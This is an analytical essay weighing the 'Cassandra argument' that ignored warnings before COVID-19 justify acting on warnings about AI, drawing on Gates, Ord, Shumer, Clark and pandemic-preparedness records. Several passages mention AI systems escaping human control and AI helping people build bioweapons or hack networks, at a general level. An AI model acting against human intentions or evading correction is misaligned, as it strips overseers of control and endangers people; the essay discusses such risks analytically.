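# Ignored pandemic warnings before COVID-19 as an argument for heeding warnings about AI

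## What is the Cassandra argument, and who has made it about AI?

COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020 and killed millions of people. In the years before, several expert bodies had warned that the world was not ready for a pandemic, as had Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder and global health philanthropist. As the story is usually told, governments did little in response. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this history as a reason to act on warnings about AI before a disaster occurs.

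The Cassandra argument is that experts were right about pandemics and nobody heeded them, so governments should act on what experts say about AI. It is named after Cassandra, a princess of Troy in Greek myth. The god Apollo gave her the gift of prophecy, but when she refused him, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She foretold the fall of Troy, but the Trojans ignored her and the city fell.

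The name is a little unfair to the people who have to decide whether to act on a warning. Unlike the audience of the myth, a government does not know from the start that the warning is right. Calling a living person a Cassandra assumes that it is, which is the point in dispute, so anyone who makes the argument needs another reason to think a present-day warning deserves action.

Warnings about AI also concern quite different harms. Some are about misuse, such as a person using AI to design a germ or break into a computer network. Others are about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them, and others are about jobs. People who compare AI with COVID-19 do not all have the same harm in mind, and the comparison fits some harms much better than others.

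### What a warning contains

A full warning about a disaster contains three claims:

- a hazard claim, that a certain disaster is likely or possible;
- a readiness claim, that society is not prepared for it;
- a remedy claim, that certain measures would prevent or reduce the harm.

A person can be right about one part of a warning and wrong about another. Suppose an adviser said in 2018 that a new respiratory virus would soon spread worldwide, that hospitals had too few masks, and that screening travellers at airports would keep the virus out. If the virus then spread and hospitals ran short of masks, the adviser would have been right about the first two claims, but this would not show that airport screening works.

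COVID-19 is therefore much better evidence for some parts of the earlier warnings than for others. It proved that a pandemic was possible, and the shortages and delays of 2020 supported the claim that countries were unprepared. But a disaster that strikes without a remedy in place provides little evidence about whether the remedy would have worked, because nobody sees what would have happened with it. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as from comparing countries that had prepared with countries that had not.

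Gates (2026) makes all three claims about AI in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, long extracts from an essay that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed in August. He warns that many jobs will vanish for good, that criminals with little skill will be able to do serious harm, and that AI could replace human relationships. He sees no evidence that leaders are dealing with these problems adequately, and says no plan exists. He proposes new national bodies; an international organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements on the ozone layer; a category of work reserved for humans; and a tax on robots and the use of AI. A reader could accept the forecast about jobs and still think the robot tax is a poor idea. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, reported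 a dispute of that kind the day after the essay came out.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the Cassandra argument runs as follows.

1. Before 2020, credible experts warned that a severe pandemic could happen and that the world was not prepared for one.
2. Governments largely failed to act on those warnings.
3. A pandemic came, and better preparation would have greatly reduced the harm.
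4. Governments therefore made a mistake, judged by what they could have known at the time.
5. Credible experts now warn that AI could cause a disaster of similar or greater size, and that the world is not prepared for it.
6. The warnings about AI resemble the warnings about pandemics in the respects that made it a mistake to ignore the warnings about pandemics.
7. Governments are again failing to act.
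8. Governments should therefore act on the warnings about AI now.

Historical records can show what the experts said and what governments did, but it is harder to establish whether better preparation would have reduced the harm, because there is no better-prepared 2020 to compare with.

The argument includes the words "judged by what they could have known at the time" because a sensible decision can still turn out badly. A homeowner on a hilltop who declines flood insurance has chosen sensibly, even if a freak flood then ruins the house. Defenders of the argument must likewise show that the evidence available in 2019 justified acting on the pandemic warnings, not just that a pandemic followed.

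Most of the dispute is about how closely the two sets of warnings resemble each other. Someone can accept every claim about pandemics and still think that the warnings about AI rest on weaker evidence, or that the proposed measures would cost far more. The conclusion is also vague until someone specifies a remedy. A government could "act" by hiring a dozen analysts or by halting the training of new AI models, and a case strong enough to justify hiring the analysts may be far too weak to justify the halt.

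### Weak, middle and strong forms

People who invoke COVID-19 in debates about AI draw conclusions of very different strength from it.

The weak form of the argument is only that a warning is not wrong just because people dismissed it. One example is enough to prove this, and the pandemic is a good one. The weak form is enough to answer critics who reject a warning because it sounds like science fiction. But it can't show that a warning is right, because many dismissed warnings deserved to be dismissed, and it offers no way to tell which ones.

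The middle form of the argument holds that credible warnings of rare, severe disasters justify preparation, even when the disaster will probably not happen in any given year. As with insurance, a precaution is worth buying when the harm it can be expected to avert is larger than its cost. COVID-19 illustrates how large the harm can be, but the case for acting on AI depends on separate estimates of how likely an AI disaster is, how bad it would be and how much a given measure would help. Critics can dispute any of those estimates. They can also ask what makes a warning credible, since no government can afford to insure itself against every imaginable disaster.

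The strong form of the Cassandra argument holds that warnings about AI are probably right because the warnings about pandemics were. But one group's success at forecasting is evidence for another group's accuracy only if the two share some method or body of evidence. Pandemic experts had centuries of past outbreaks to work from, and the people who warn about AI are mostly different people with different evidence. COVID-19 is also a famous case because the warning came true, so it is not representative of warnings in general.

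Gates, Ord, Clark and Shumer are the best-known people to have drawn the comparison, and none of them asserts the strong form of the argument. Listeners may still think they are asserting it, especially when the speaker was right about pandemics.

### The first versions, in 2020 and 2021

The first half of the Cassandra argument, that experts foresaw a disaster but others failed to prepare for it, appeared within weeks of the first lockdowns. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published Gronlund's (2020) *COVID-19 & Catastrophic Risk* on its website on 13 April 2020. Gronlund wrote that neither the pandemic nor the lack of preparation for it had surprised researchers, and asked why nobody had planned ahead. The institute then asked experts in risk management, medicine, biology, engineering and other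 fields what COVID-19 could teach about preparing for other catastrophic risks. Gronlund's introduction does not name AI.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on threats to humanity's survival, accepted a similar invitation a year later and did name AI. In June 2021 the science writer Chivers (2021) described a report Ord co-wrote for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The report named engineered pathogens and AI as the two most likely causes of a disaster that would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

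Ord and his co-authors treated the pandemic mainly as an opportunity. They argued that Britain was able to build the National Health Service and a welfare state after the Second World War, and countries together were able to build the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, because the tragedy was fresh in people's minds. After COVID-19, they argued, voters might similarly accept spending on dangers that governments normally neglect. Ord added that countries should look beyond the next coronavirus, since they would naturally be tempted to prepare very well for the disaster that had just happened.

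Unlike the eight steps above, this reasoning treats the pandemic as a motive to act, not as evidence that AI is dangerous. The window is a good time to act if the separate case for worrying about AI is sound, but otherwise it only makes wasting money easier.

For AI, the report recommended research on safety, monitoring, more technical expertise in government, and keeping AI systems out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. For pandemics, it recommended a national body for biological threats and wider use of metagenomics, which involves sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample and comparing it with a database of known pathogens. It also proposed a government Chief Risk Officer and a National Extreme Risk Institute. Chivers put the total cost at under £50 million a year, and the cost of COVID-19 to Britain up to then at about £300 billion, or 6,000 times as much. On those figures,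 a year of spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another loss of that size by 1 in 6,000.

This is the middle form of the argument with numbers added, and it is hard to reject when the cost is so low. But the £50 million covers both pathogens and AI. Better detection of new diseases might justify the whole sum by itself, and if it does, the calculation doesn't show whether the money for AI is well spent.

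Chivers himself mentioned the "Cassandras" among infectious disease experts and recalled that in 2019 a virus bringing the world to a standstill would have sounded like a film plot, much as talk of an AI catastrophe did to many people in 2021. He also pointed out that a disaster with a 1% chance each year will probably happen within a lifetime. Over 80 years, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%.

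To estimate the probability of an AI disaster, Chivers used surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI at about one in six. Only about a third of those approached had replied, so he was sceptical of the figure, but he noted that even a tenth of it would exceed 1%. Dividing by ten is a guess at how far wrong the surveys might be, and a reader who thinks AI researchers cannot forecast such things at all will find the smaller number no more informative than the larger one. Still, this is the right kind of step for the middle form of the argument, because it estimates the danger from AI directly instead of inferring it from the pandemic.

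### Gates's letter and the same-hazard version

In his annual letter of 9 January 2026, Bill Gates named two big challenges from AI over the next decade: its use by bad actors and its effect on jobs (Pringle, 2026, *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, Fortune). On the first, he recalled his 2015 TED talk, where he warned that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and wrote that proper preparation would have made the suffering from COVID-19 dramatically smaller. He then warned that people acting outside any government could design a biological weapon with the help of open-source AI, which he called "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic.

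In this passage, Gates fears that AI will help somebody cause a pandemic. This is the same-hazard version of the Cassandra argument. Unlike the version by analogy, it does not require anyone to show that a warning about computers resembles a warning about viruses, because the hazard is the one that the earlier experts warned about. COVID-19 is direct evidence of what a pandemic can do and how badly countries can handle one.

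The same-hazard version depends on a factual premise instead of the resemblance. The premise is that AI gives real help to someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen and could not otherwise do it. Only evidence about AI systems and laboratory work can establish that, so having been right about pandemics in 2015 does not help. The word "open-source" also matters, because anyone can download an open-source model and run it privately, and the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back.

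The same-hazard version also makes it easier to choose a remedy. Some precautions, such as disease surveillance of the kind Ord and his colleagues proposed, work against both natural and engineered outbreaks, so they would be worth having even if the fear about AI turned out to be exaggerated. Other precautions apply only to AI. In an interview with GeekWire in August 2026, Gates proposed mandatory monitoring of every AI model that can design new molecules, including free models, under rules that would stop a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. The case for these precautions depends entirely on how much AI really helps people engineer an outbreak.

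The same-hazard version cannot support warnings about other harms. It has no bearing on unemployment, or on loss of control unless the uncontrolled system itself makes a pathogen. Readers of the January letter sometimes applied the argument more broadly. When the letter appeared, GeekWire reported that Gates was likening the whole situation with AI to his warnings before COVID-19, and that the world needed to act before AI's disruptions became unmanageable. In the letter, Gates uses the TED talk only to introduce the passage on bioterrorism. He later discusses jobs as a separate challenge, without comparing it to the pandemic.

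He closes the letter by citing the human ability to anticipate problems and prepare for them as one of his two reasons for optimism. This is odd, since he has just described the failure to prepare for COVID-19.

### The comparison with February 2020

A month later, a different comparison reached a far larger audience. Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that makes AI writing tools. In *Something big is happening in AI*, which Fortune published in shortened form on 11 February, Shumer (2026) asks readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric. Three weeks later, he writes, the world had changed. He believes AI is now at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". Pavón says in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read the essay more than 70 million times.

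The experts in the Cassandra argument warned of a pandemic that had not begun, but by February 2020 the virus was already spreading. According to Gronlund's chronology, outbreaks were growing in 30 cities in 26 countries by the end of January, almost six weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. In those weeks, people wrongly discounted signs they could already see. Shumer's comparison with February 2020 therefore assumes that the early signs of the AI disruption are visible now and that the rest will follow quickly, which the Cassandra argument does not need to assume.

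The warning signs he cites come mostly from his own work. He describes an app to an AI system in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to find the app built and tested. He expects workers in law, finance, medicine and customer service to have the same experience within one to five years. He mainly worries about the loss of office jobs, and in the Fortune version he advises individuals to pay for the best AI models, practise with them for an hour a day and build up savings. Apart from its opening image, the essay offers little to someone who wants governments to guard against an AI catastrophe.

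Critics attacked that image. Pavón replied that COVID-19 was biological and spread fast regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations. This is a good reply to warnings about jobs, because a hospital that wants to replace staff with software has to buy the software, insure it and answer for its errors, all of which takes time. The reply is much weaker against the fear of misuse, since a group that wants to build a biological weapon does not have to follow an institution's purchasing process. Pavón also remarked that nobody needed a long essay to be convinced that COVID-19 was real. That was true by April 2020, but many people still needed convincing in February, the month Shumer chose.

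John Coogan, who co-hosts a daily technology show, made two objections. In *AI Is Not Covid*, he pointed out that infections follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. He expected AI to reach daily life as a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust between them. The eventual flattening isn't very reassuring, because the first wave of COVID-19 did its damage while the curve was still rising. Coogan himself thinks AI has far more room to grow than the virus had. His second objection is stronger. Anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to alert everyone at once, but AI systems that write code affect software engineers first and most other people later or less. He wrote that surgery patients, for example, still want the surgeon to operate.

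Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Shumer that AI can now do long and complex tasks very quickly. Both are affiliated with the Abundance Institute, an American think tank. They objected to the use of a deadly pandemic to introduce a technology they regard as an opportunity. They argued that the comparison spreads fear, pressures legislators to restrict AI, and encourages the panicked behaviour of 2020, which they considered badly calibrated even for a real pandemic. They would prefer laws that protect access to computing and a tax credit for training workers to use AI.

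That last criticism applies to more than Shumer's essay. People who cite COVID-19 in support of early action usually remember the failure to prepare. Others remember closed schools and rules that outlasted their purpose, and conclude that frightened governments overreact. Anyone who invokes the pandemic has to argue for one of these readings, because listeners will not all assume the same one.

### Clark's Oxford lecture

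Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. After he gave a lecture at the University of Oxford on 20 May 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he had compared the failure to prepare for AI with the failure to prepare for pandemics such as COVID-19. His own transcript, in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), contains a narrower comparison and only one mention of the pandemic, near the end. Clark said that if people stand by while AI systems multiply, events will force them to react, as happened to societies that were guilty of "acting too late in the face of the COVID exponential". He did not mention experts whom nobody believed. His comparison is closer to Shumer's reference to February 2020 than to the myth of Cassandra, since it concerns a process that had already started and was growing faster than people grasped.

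Clark came closer to the Cassandra argument in the public conversation after the lecture. He said that some modelling of fast-spreading viruses had existed before COVID-19, but people had still felt underprepared, and more work on scenarios would have helped. He proposed that the British government employ 10 to 20 people solely to work out what happens if the technologists are right about AI, and said this would make Britain better prepared than any other country. The Cosmos Institute, which co-organised the lecture, published the conversation.

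The hazard Clark described was much larger than the remedy. He told his audience that one could construct plausible scenarios in which AI kills every person on Earth, and NDTV quoted him as speaking of a "non-zero chance" of this. Almost anything has a non-zero chance, so the phrase alone would not justify an expensive precaution. But twenty salaries cost little, and the middle form of the argument is enough to support a request of that size. Clark also said that slower development would probably be good if countries and companies could coordinate it. He saw competition between them as the obstacle, and he did not claim that the pandemic showed how to achieve this coordination.

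He said that Anthropic had studied the growing ability of AI systems to hack into computers, published its findings, and made some preparations, but still found that it had prepared too little when its own model Mythos turned out to be capable of very advanced hacking. Cassandra's problem was that nobody believed her, but Anthropic had issued the warning itself and presumably believed it, which complicates the comparison. If a single company can be underprepared for a danger it warned about, persuading governments that the experts are right may not be enough to make them ready.

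### How Gates changed his mind

Gates matters more to the Cassandra argument than the others do, because he is the only prominent person who gave a well-known warning about pandemics and now warns about AI. He has been less consistent about AI than about pandemics.

Gates was calm about AI in 2023. According to *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, a summary of his essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, he thought the AI advances of the preceding months had not made the problem of controlling AI more urgent, though he expected questions about it to become more pressing with time. In July, he wrote in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* that it was fair to be concerned that a future AI might want to get rid of humanity. He then concentrated on present and near-term risks, such as deepfakes, job losses and biased systems, as WRAL TechWire's *Musk announces new AI company* (2023) reported. Henshall (2023)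 summed up his position in the headline *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*.

Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* (2023) quotes Gates as writing that the best reason to think people could manage the risks of AI was that "we have done it before". He meant that society had learned to control the dangers of earlier inventions. He could have drawn the opposite lesson from COVID-19, then a recent memory, and in January 2026 he did. By August he was also rejecting the comforting precedents, arguing that the move from farms to offices took generations and created new work for human minds, while AI may replace those minds. History contains both successes and failures of preparation, and a writer who picks one example has usually already decided on the conclusion.

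Bill Gates became much more pessimistic about AI during 2026. His January letter still offered optimism "with footnotes". On 26 August, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) quoted him as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. In interviews a month later, reported in *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he said that AI could drive events that cause a billion deaths and could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions of people. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) had reported him making that comparison while also offering reassurance, but by September 2026 he was saying that the new danger made nuclear weapons "look like nothing".

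AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, so Gates shouldn't be faulted for changing his mind. The change does affect how much weight his testimony deserves, but the effect differs from one harm to another. He has thought for more than a decade about the damage an engineered pandemic would do, and he was publicly right that the world was unprepared. His statement that AI has already given terrorists the power to cause one is a claim about what current systems can do, and his record on pandemics is not evidence for it.

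Gates's views are weak evidence about loss of control. Osmonbekov reported that Gates considers misuse the imminent risk and systems that escape human control a more distant one. In August, Gates told GeekWire that he used to think of loss of control as a problem for "many years from now" but was no longer convinced. He had been shaken by a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who said that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as those systems improve. Gates's alarm counts for a little because he used to be less worried, but he was passing on a specialist's judgment. Anyone who wants to know whether loss of control is a serious danger has to examine Greenblatt's reasons, which have nothing to do with Gates's 2015 TED talk.

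## What did the warnings before COVID-19 say, and what was done about them?

The Cassandra argument starts from the premises that credible experts warned of a severe pandemic before 2020 and that governments largely failed to act. Documents from the time confirm the first premise. The second is only partly true, because governments did a good deal to prepare for pandemics, though much of it was aimed at a different disease.

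### Gates's talk in 2015

Bill Gates gave the best-known warning at a TED conference in Vancouver in 2015, near the end of an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in West Africa. According to Rev's *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*, he said that if anything killed over 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. Health workers had contained Ebola partly because it does not spread through the air and leaves most patients bedridden by the time they are contagious. Gates warned that in the next outbreak, infectious people might feel well enough to board a plane.

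COVID-19 matched this closely. It spread through the air, and many infected people had no symptoms. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, cites an estimate of about 22 million excess deaths worldwide. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times, whether or not they were recorded as COVID-19. The estimate is more than twice the 10 million deaths Gates mentioned.

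Gates said the problem during the Ebola epidemic was that there was no system for responding, rather than a system that worked badly. No team of epidemiologists was ready to travel, he said, no medical team was ready to follow them, and nobody was responsible for working out which treatments and tests to use. The World Health Organization (WHO) had funding to monitor epidemics but not to do this work. Case reports came in on paper and were very inaccurate.

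He proposed five remedies, several of them borrowed from the way armies prepare for war:

- stronger health systems in poor countries, which would also notice new outbreaks early;
- a reserve corps of trained medical workers;
- cooperation between those workers and the military, which can move people and supplies quickly;
- simulations, which he called "germ games";
- much more research on vaccines and diagnostic tests.

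He had no exact budget but was sure the cost would be modest compared with the $3 trillion the World Bank estimated a worldwide flu epidemic would destroy.

Some of these remedies suit Ebola better than COVID-19. A reserve corps that flies to the scene helps a lot when an epidemic is confined to three countries, but much less when every country needs its own doctors at once. Stronger clinics in poor countries would save many lives, but COVID-19 also overwhelmed rich countries with modern hospitals. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in 2020 that this had surprised the world.

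### The warnings of 2019

Three more warnings came in the last months before the pandemic. From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion to rehearse its response to H7N9, a strain of bird flu. The White House National Security Council, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. HuffPost later wrote that, in the scenario, international tourists spread the virus from China.

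HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists problems that came up again a few months later during COVID-19. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no means of assigning tasks to other departments. The government's main disaster fund probably could not pay, because an influenza pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the relevant law. HHS would have to ask Congress for the more than $10 billion it needed immediately, and in the meantime other countries could buy up the available protective equipment. American factories could not make enough vaccines, syringes or N95 masks, and foreign factories could not make up the difference. Participants were also confused about when schools would close, since the timing varied from state to state.

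In 2018, the World Bank and WHO set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts. Its first annual report, *A World at Risk* (2019), published on 18 September, warned of a fast-moving and highly lethal respiratory pandemic and said the world was not prepared. Only a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty on outbreaks. The board asked leaders to take seven actions, including appointing a national coordinator with authority across government, paying for vaccine research and extra manufacturing capacity, and sharing the genome of any new pathogen immediately.

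The third warning, *Event 201*, is the most famous because its imaginary virus was a coronavirus. On 18 October, 15 leaders from business, government and public health spent three and a half hours in a New York hotel managing an invented pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted the exercise with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. The players included George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama. The exercise attracted little attention at the time. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* names the Telegraph as apparently the only major British outlet to report on it.

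Though vivid, these three warnings are poor examples of ignored warnings because they left governments almost no time to act. HHS's cover letter for the Crimson Contagion findings is dated 9 December 2019, and doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases in late December. The monitoring board set a deadline of September 2020 for its first steps, which was six months after WHO declared a pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published their recommendations from Event 201 on 17 January, when the virus was already spreading. HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about the lessons of Crimson Contagion. That criticism may be fair, but even an energetic government could not have built a mask industry between August and January.

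The charge that governments ignored warnings therefore has to rest on earlier warnings, and there were many. According to the Council on Foreign Relations task force, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2005 that a severe pandemic could kill two million Americans and shrink the US economy by 5%. The monitoring board reviewed what expert panels had recommended after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, and found that governments and agencies had carried out many of the recommendations poorly or not at all. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) says officials and experts had warned of deficient planning for decades. At the launch of *A World at Risk*, the head of WHO said the most worrying thing was that the message was not new. "But we have not been listening," he added, according to WHO's *Global Preparedness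 Board Annual Report Launch* (2019).

Some American decision-makers knew about the problem a year before COVID-19. In January 2019, three members of Congress and two senior Trump administration officials took part in a pandemic simulation in Washington, according to *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

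### How the warnings compare with what happened

These warnings described a possible disaster, and only Gates said anything about when it might come. The table compares these descriptions with COVID-19.

| Warning | Pathogen | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2015 | Airborne virus like the 1918 influenza | Over 30 million deaths |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | H7N9 bird flu | 110 million Americans ill |
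| *A World at Risk*, September 2019 | Lethal respiratory pathogen, such as a very deadly influenza | 50 to 80 million deaths |
| Event 201, October 2019 | New coronavirus, from bats through pigs to people | 65 million deaths in 18 months |
| What happened | New coronavirus | About 22 million excess deaths |

The hazard claims were right about the kind of disaster. Their death tolls were too high, but the warners had deliberately chosen severe cases rather than best guesses. The Event 201 exercise deserves no special credit for choosing a coronavirus. Its organisers insisted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (24 January 2020) that they had made no prediction and that their invented virus differed from the real one.

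Another pandemic within a few decades was also a fairly safe prediction. Hallett's list of past outbreaks includes influenza pandemics that began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009, or about one every 20 years. The severity of the next one was uncertain. Of those five, only the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and the 2009 pandemic did less damage than a typical influenza season. In 2015 a sceptic could reasonably have expected another pandemic but doubted that it would be catastrophic.

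The claims about readiness proved the most accurate. HHS had foreseen the scramble for protective equipment in some detail, and the Council on Foreign Relations task force confirmed that acute shortages of masks, gowns and critical drugs followed in the United States and around the world. Hallett concluded that Britain was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone COVID-19. These claims were also the easiest to check in advance, because anyone in 2019 could count the factories that made N95 masks without predicting a pandemic.

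The remedies proposed in the warnings have a mixed record, with vaccine research having the best. In background material for Clade X, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the United States to become able to produce vaccines for new pathogens "within months not years" (since posted as *Implications of Clade X for National Policy*, 2022). Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials in December 2020, less than a year after scientists identified the virus. This was faster than even specialists expected. The Event 201 scenario, as quoted in Nautilus' *The good and bad news of a coronavirus pandemic model*, ruled out any vaccine in the first year. Governments also spent enormous sums on vaccines once the pandemic had begun, so earlier research deserves only part of the credit.

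Event 201's recommendation that countries keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic now looks doubtful. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020, and the Council on Foreign Relations task force counted it among the countries with a strong early response. New Zealand's success does not show that the advice was wrong everywhere, because closing a border does great economic harm and is easier for a remote island nation than for Belgium. But a government that followed this advice strictly would have given up a measure that seems to have worked for some countries.

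Other remedies were never tried, so nobody knows how much difference Gates's reserve corps or a national coordinator in every country would have made.

### What governments did before 2020

The United States had been planning for a pandemic since at least 2005, when the White House published a *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza*. After Ebola reached West Africa, Congress allocated $5.4 billion in emergency funding for treatment and prevention at home and abroad. Some of it went to the HHS office that later ran Crimson Contagion, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. The Obama administration also launched the Global Health Security Agenda in 2014 with some 30 countries and international organisations, and provided more than $1 billion over five years to help poorer countries detect and control outbreaks. The Trump administration stayed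 in the programme but cut its funding and staff. Federal agencies had also drawn up various joint plans for biological emergencies, according to *Biodefense* (2021) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

When HHS tested the two main pandemic plans in the Crimson Contagion exercise, it found that neither set out how the federal government should be organised if HHS was in charge. Officials had not settled who would give the orders, which is a different failing from ignoring a warning, because they had taken the danger seriously enough to write hundreds of pages about it.

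Governments also built new institutions. In 2017, Germany, India, Japan and Norway joined the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum to found the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for research on vaccines against epidemic diseases. By June 2019 it had raised $750 million. Gates had called for this kind of research in 2015, and his foundation helped to pay for it. After Ebola, WHO created an emergencies programme and a fund that can release money within a day or two of an outbreak. By the time of *A World at Risk*, WHO had used the fund for 70 events in 48 countries, and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had emptied it.

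By July 2019, according to the monitoring board, 102 countries had volunteered for an outside assessment of their ability to handle outbreaks. Fifty-nine had written a national plan to fix the weaknesses, and 51 had worked out what the plan would cost, but none had fully funded it. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build up their defences, but never checked whether the help arrived.

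More than a hundred governments had agreed to study the problem, so "ignored" is the wrong word. They accepted that the problem existed but put off paying to fix it. Laboratories and trained staff cost money every year, while assessments and plans are cheap and politicians can announce them straight away.

Much of what they did pay for was also specific to influenza. According to the monitoring board, the world could make an estimated 6.4 billion doses of influenza vaccine, and a network of 151 laboratories in 115 countries watched for new strains. WHO members had agreed on rules for sharing influenza samples and the vaccines made from them, but no such rules covered other diseases. The board found "very little progress" on drugs and vaccines for other respiratory pathogens.

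### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

The harm from this focus on influenza was clearest in Britain. Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents, and for its first report it took more than 200 witness statements and heard 68 witnesses. Hallett notes that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking published that year, encouraged this belief.

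The UK government had long planned for a major influenza pandemic and held exercises to test its plans. But its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered only influenza. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett said that the government had never properly tested this strategy and neither applied nor adapted it in 2020.

A plan for one respiratory virus might work tolerably well for another, but in Hallett's account Britain's strategy paid too little attention to prevention. It dealt mainly with how to cope with a disease that would spread anyway. Britain therefore had no system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected that it could expand quickly, although this is one of the first lines of defence against a new disease. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* recounts that Britain abandoned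 community testing in the spring of 2020, just as the virus was taking off.

Planners had good reasons to focus on influenza. It had caused five pandemics since 1918, and the two dangerous coronaviruses known before 2019 had killed far fewer people. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and research available before 2020 put the deaths from MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) at 866. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat from any pathogen, and that giving it priority was understandable. She criticizes planners for doing so to the near exclusion of everything else. Scientists already used the name "Disease X" for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic, so the possibility of a surprise was well known. Even though planners could not have known that a coronavirus was coming, they could have asked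 which parts of the plan would be useless if the virus was not influenza.

The experts were partly to blame. Hallett found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and that "groupthink" often spoiled their advice. She recommended that government regularly bring in "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the official reasoning. The story of Cassandra, the prophet the Trojans refused to believe, fits this badly, because British ministers went wrong partly by believing their advisers too readily.

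The British government also failed to act on much of the advice it had accepted. In 2016, a large exercise called Cygnus exposed worrying gaps in the country's readiness for an influenza pandemic. The government planned to deal with them by 2018, but by June 2020 it had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations, according to the BBC. One cause, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, was that officials who should have been working on pandemics had to prepare instead for shortages of food, fuel and medicine in case Britain left the European Union without a deal, a possible emergency with a set date.

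### What South Korea and Taiwan had that Britain lacked

South Korea and Taiwan had the same international warnings as Britain, but they could also learn from recent outbreaks of their own. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East, and it spread through the country's hospitals. South Korea then improved its system for detecting and investigating infectious diseases, and in 2018 it contained a potential second MERS outbreak.

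The difference was obvious within weeks of COVID-19's arrival. South Korea confirmed its first case within a day of the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations task force, South Korea tested three times as many people per capita, and its death rate in the first months was far lower. After one infected person visited several nightclubs in a single evening in May 2020, health workers carried out more than 65,000 tests in the area within a week, found 170 infections and stopped the outbreak. The country avoided the strict lockdowns that Britain, France and Italy imposed.

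In the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment first report UK Covid 19 Inquiry published*, an expert similarly argued that experience of SARS and MERS had left Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong better prepared than Britain. Taiwan and South Korea, for instance, had digital systems that could link a patient's travel records to their contacts. Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from abroad. Nobody can test that claim, but Hunt had no incentive to exaggerate what his own department missed.

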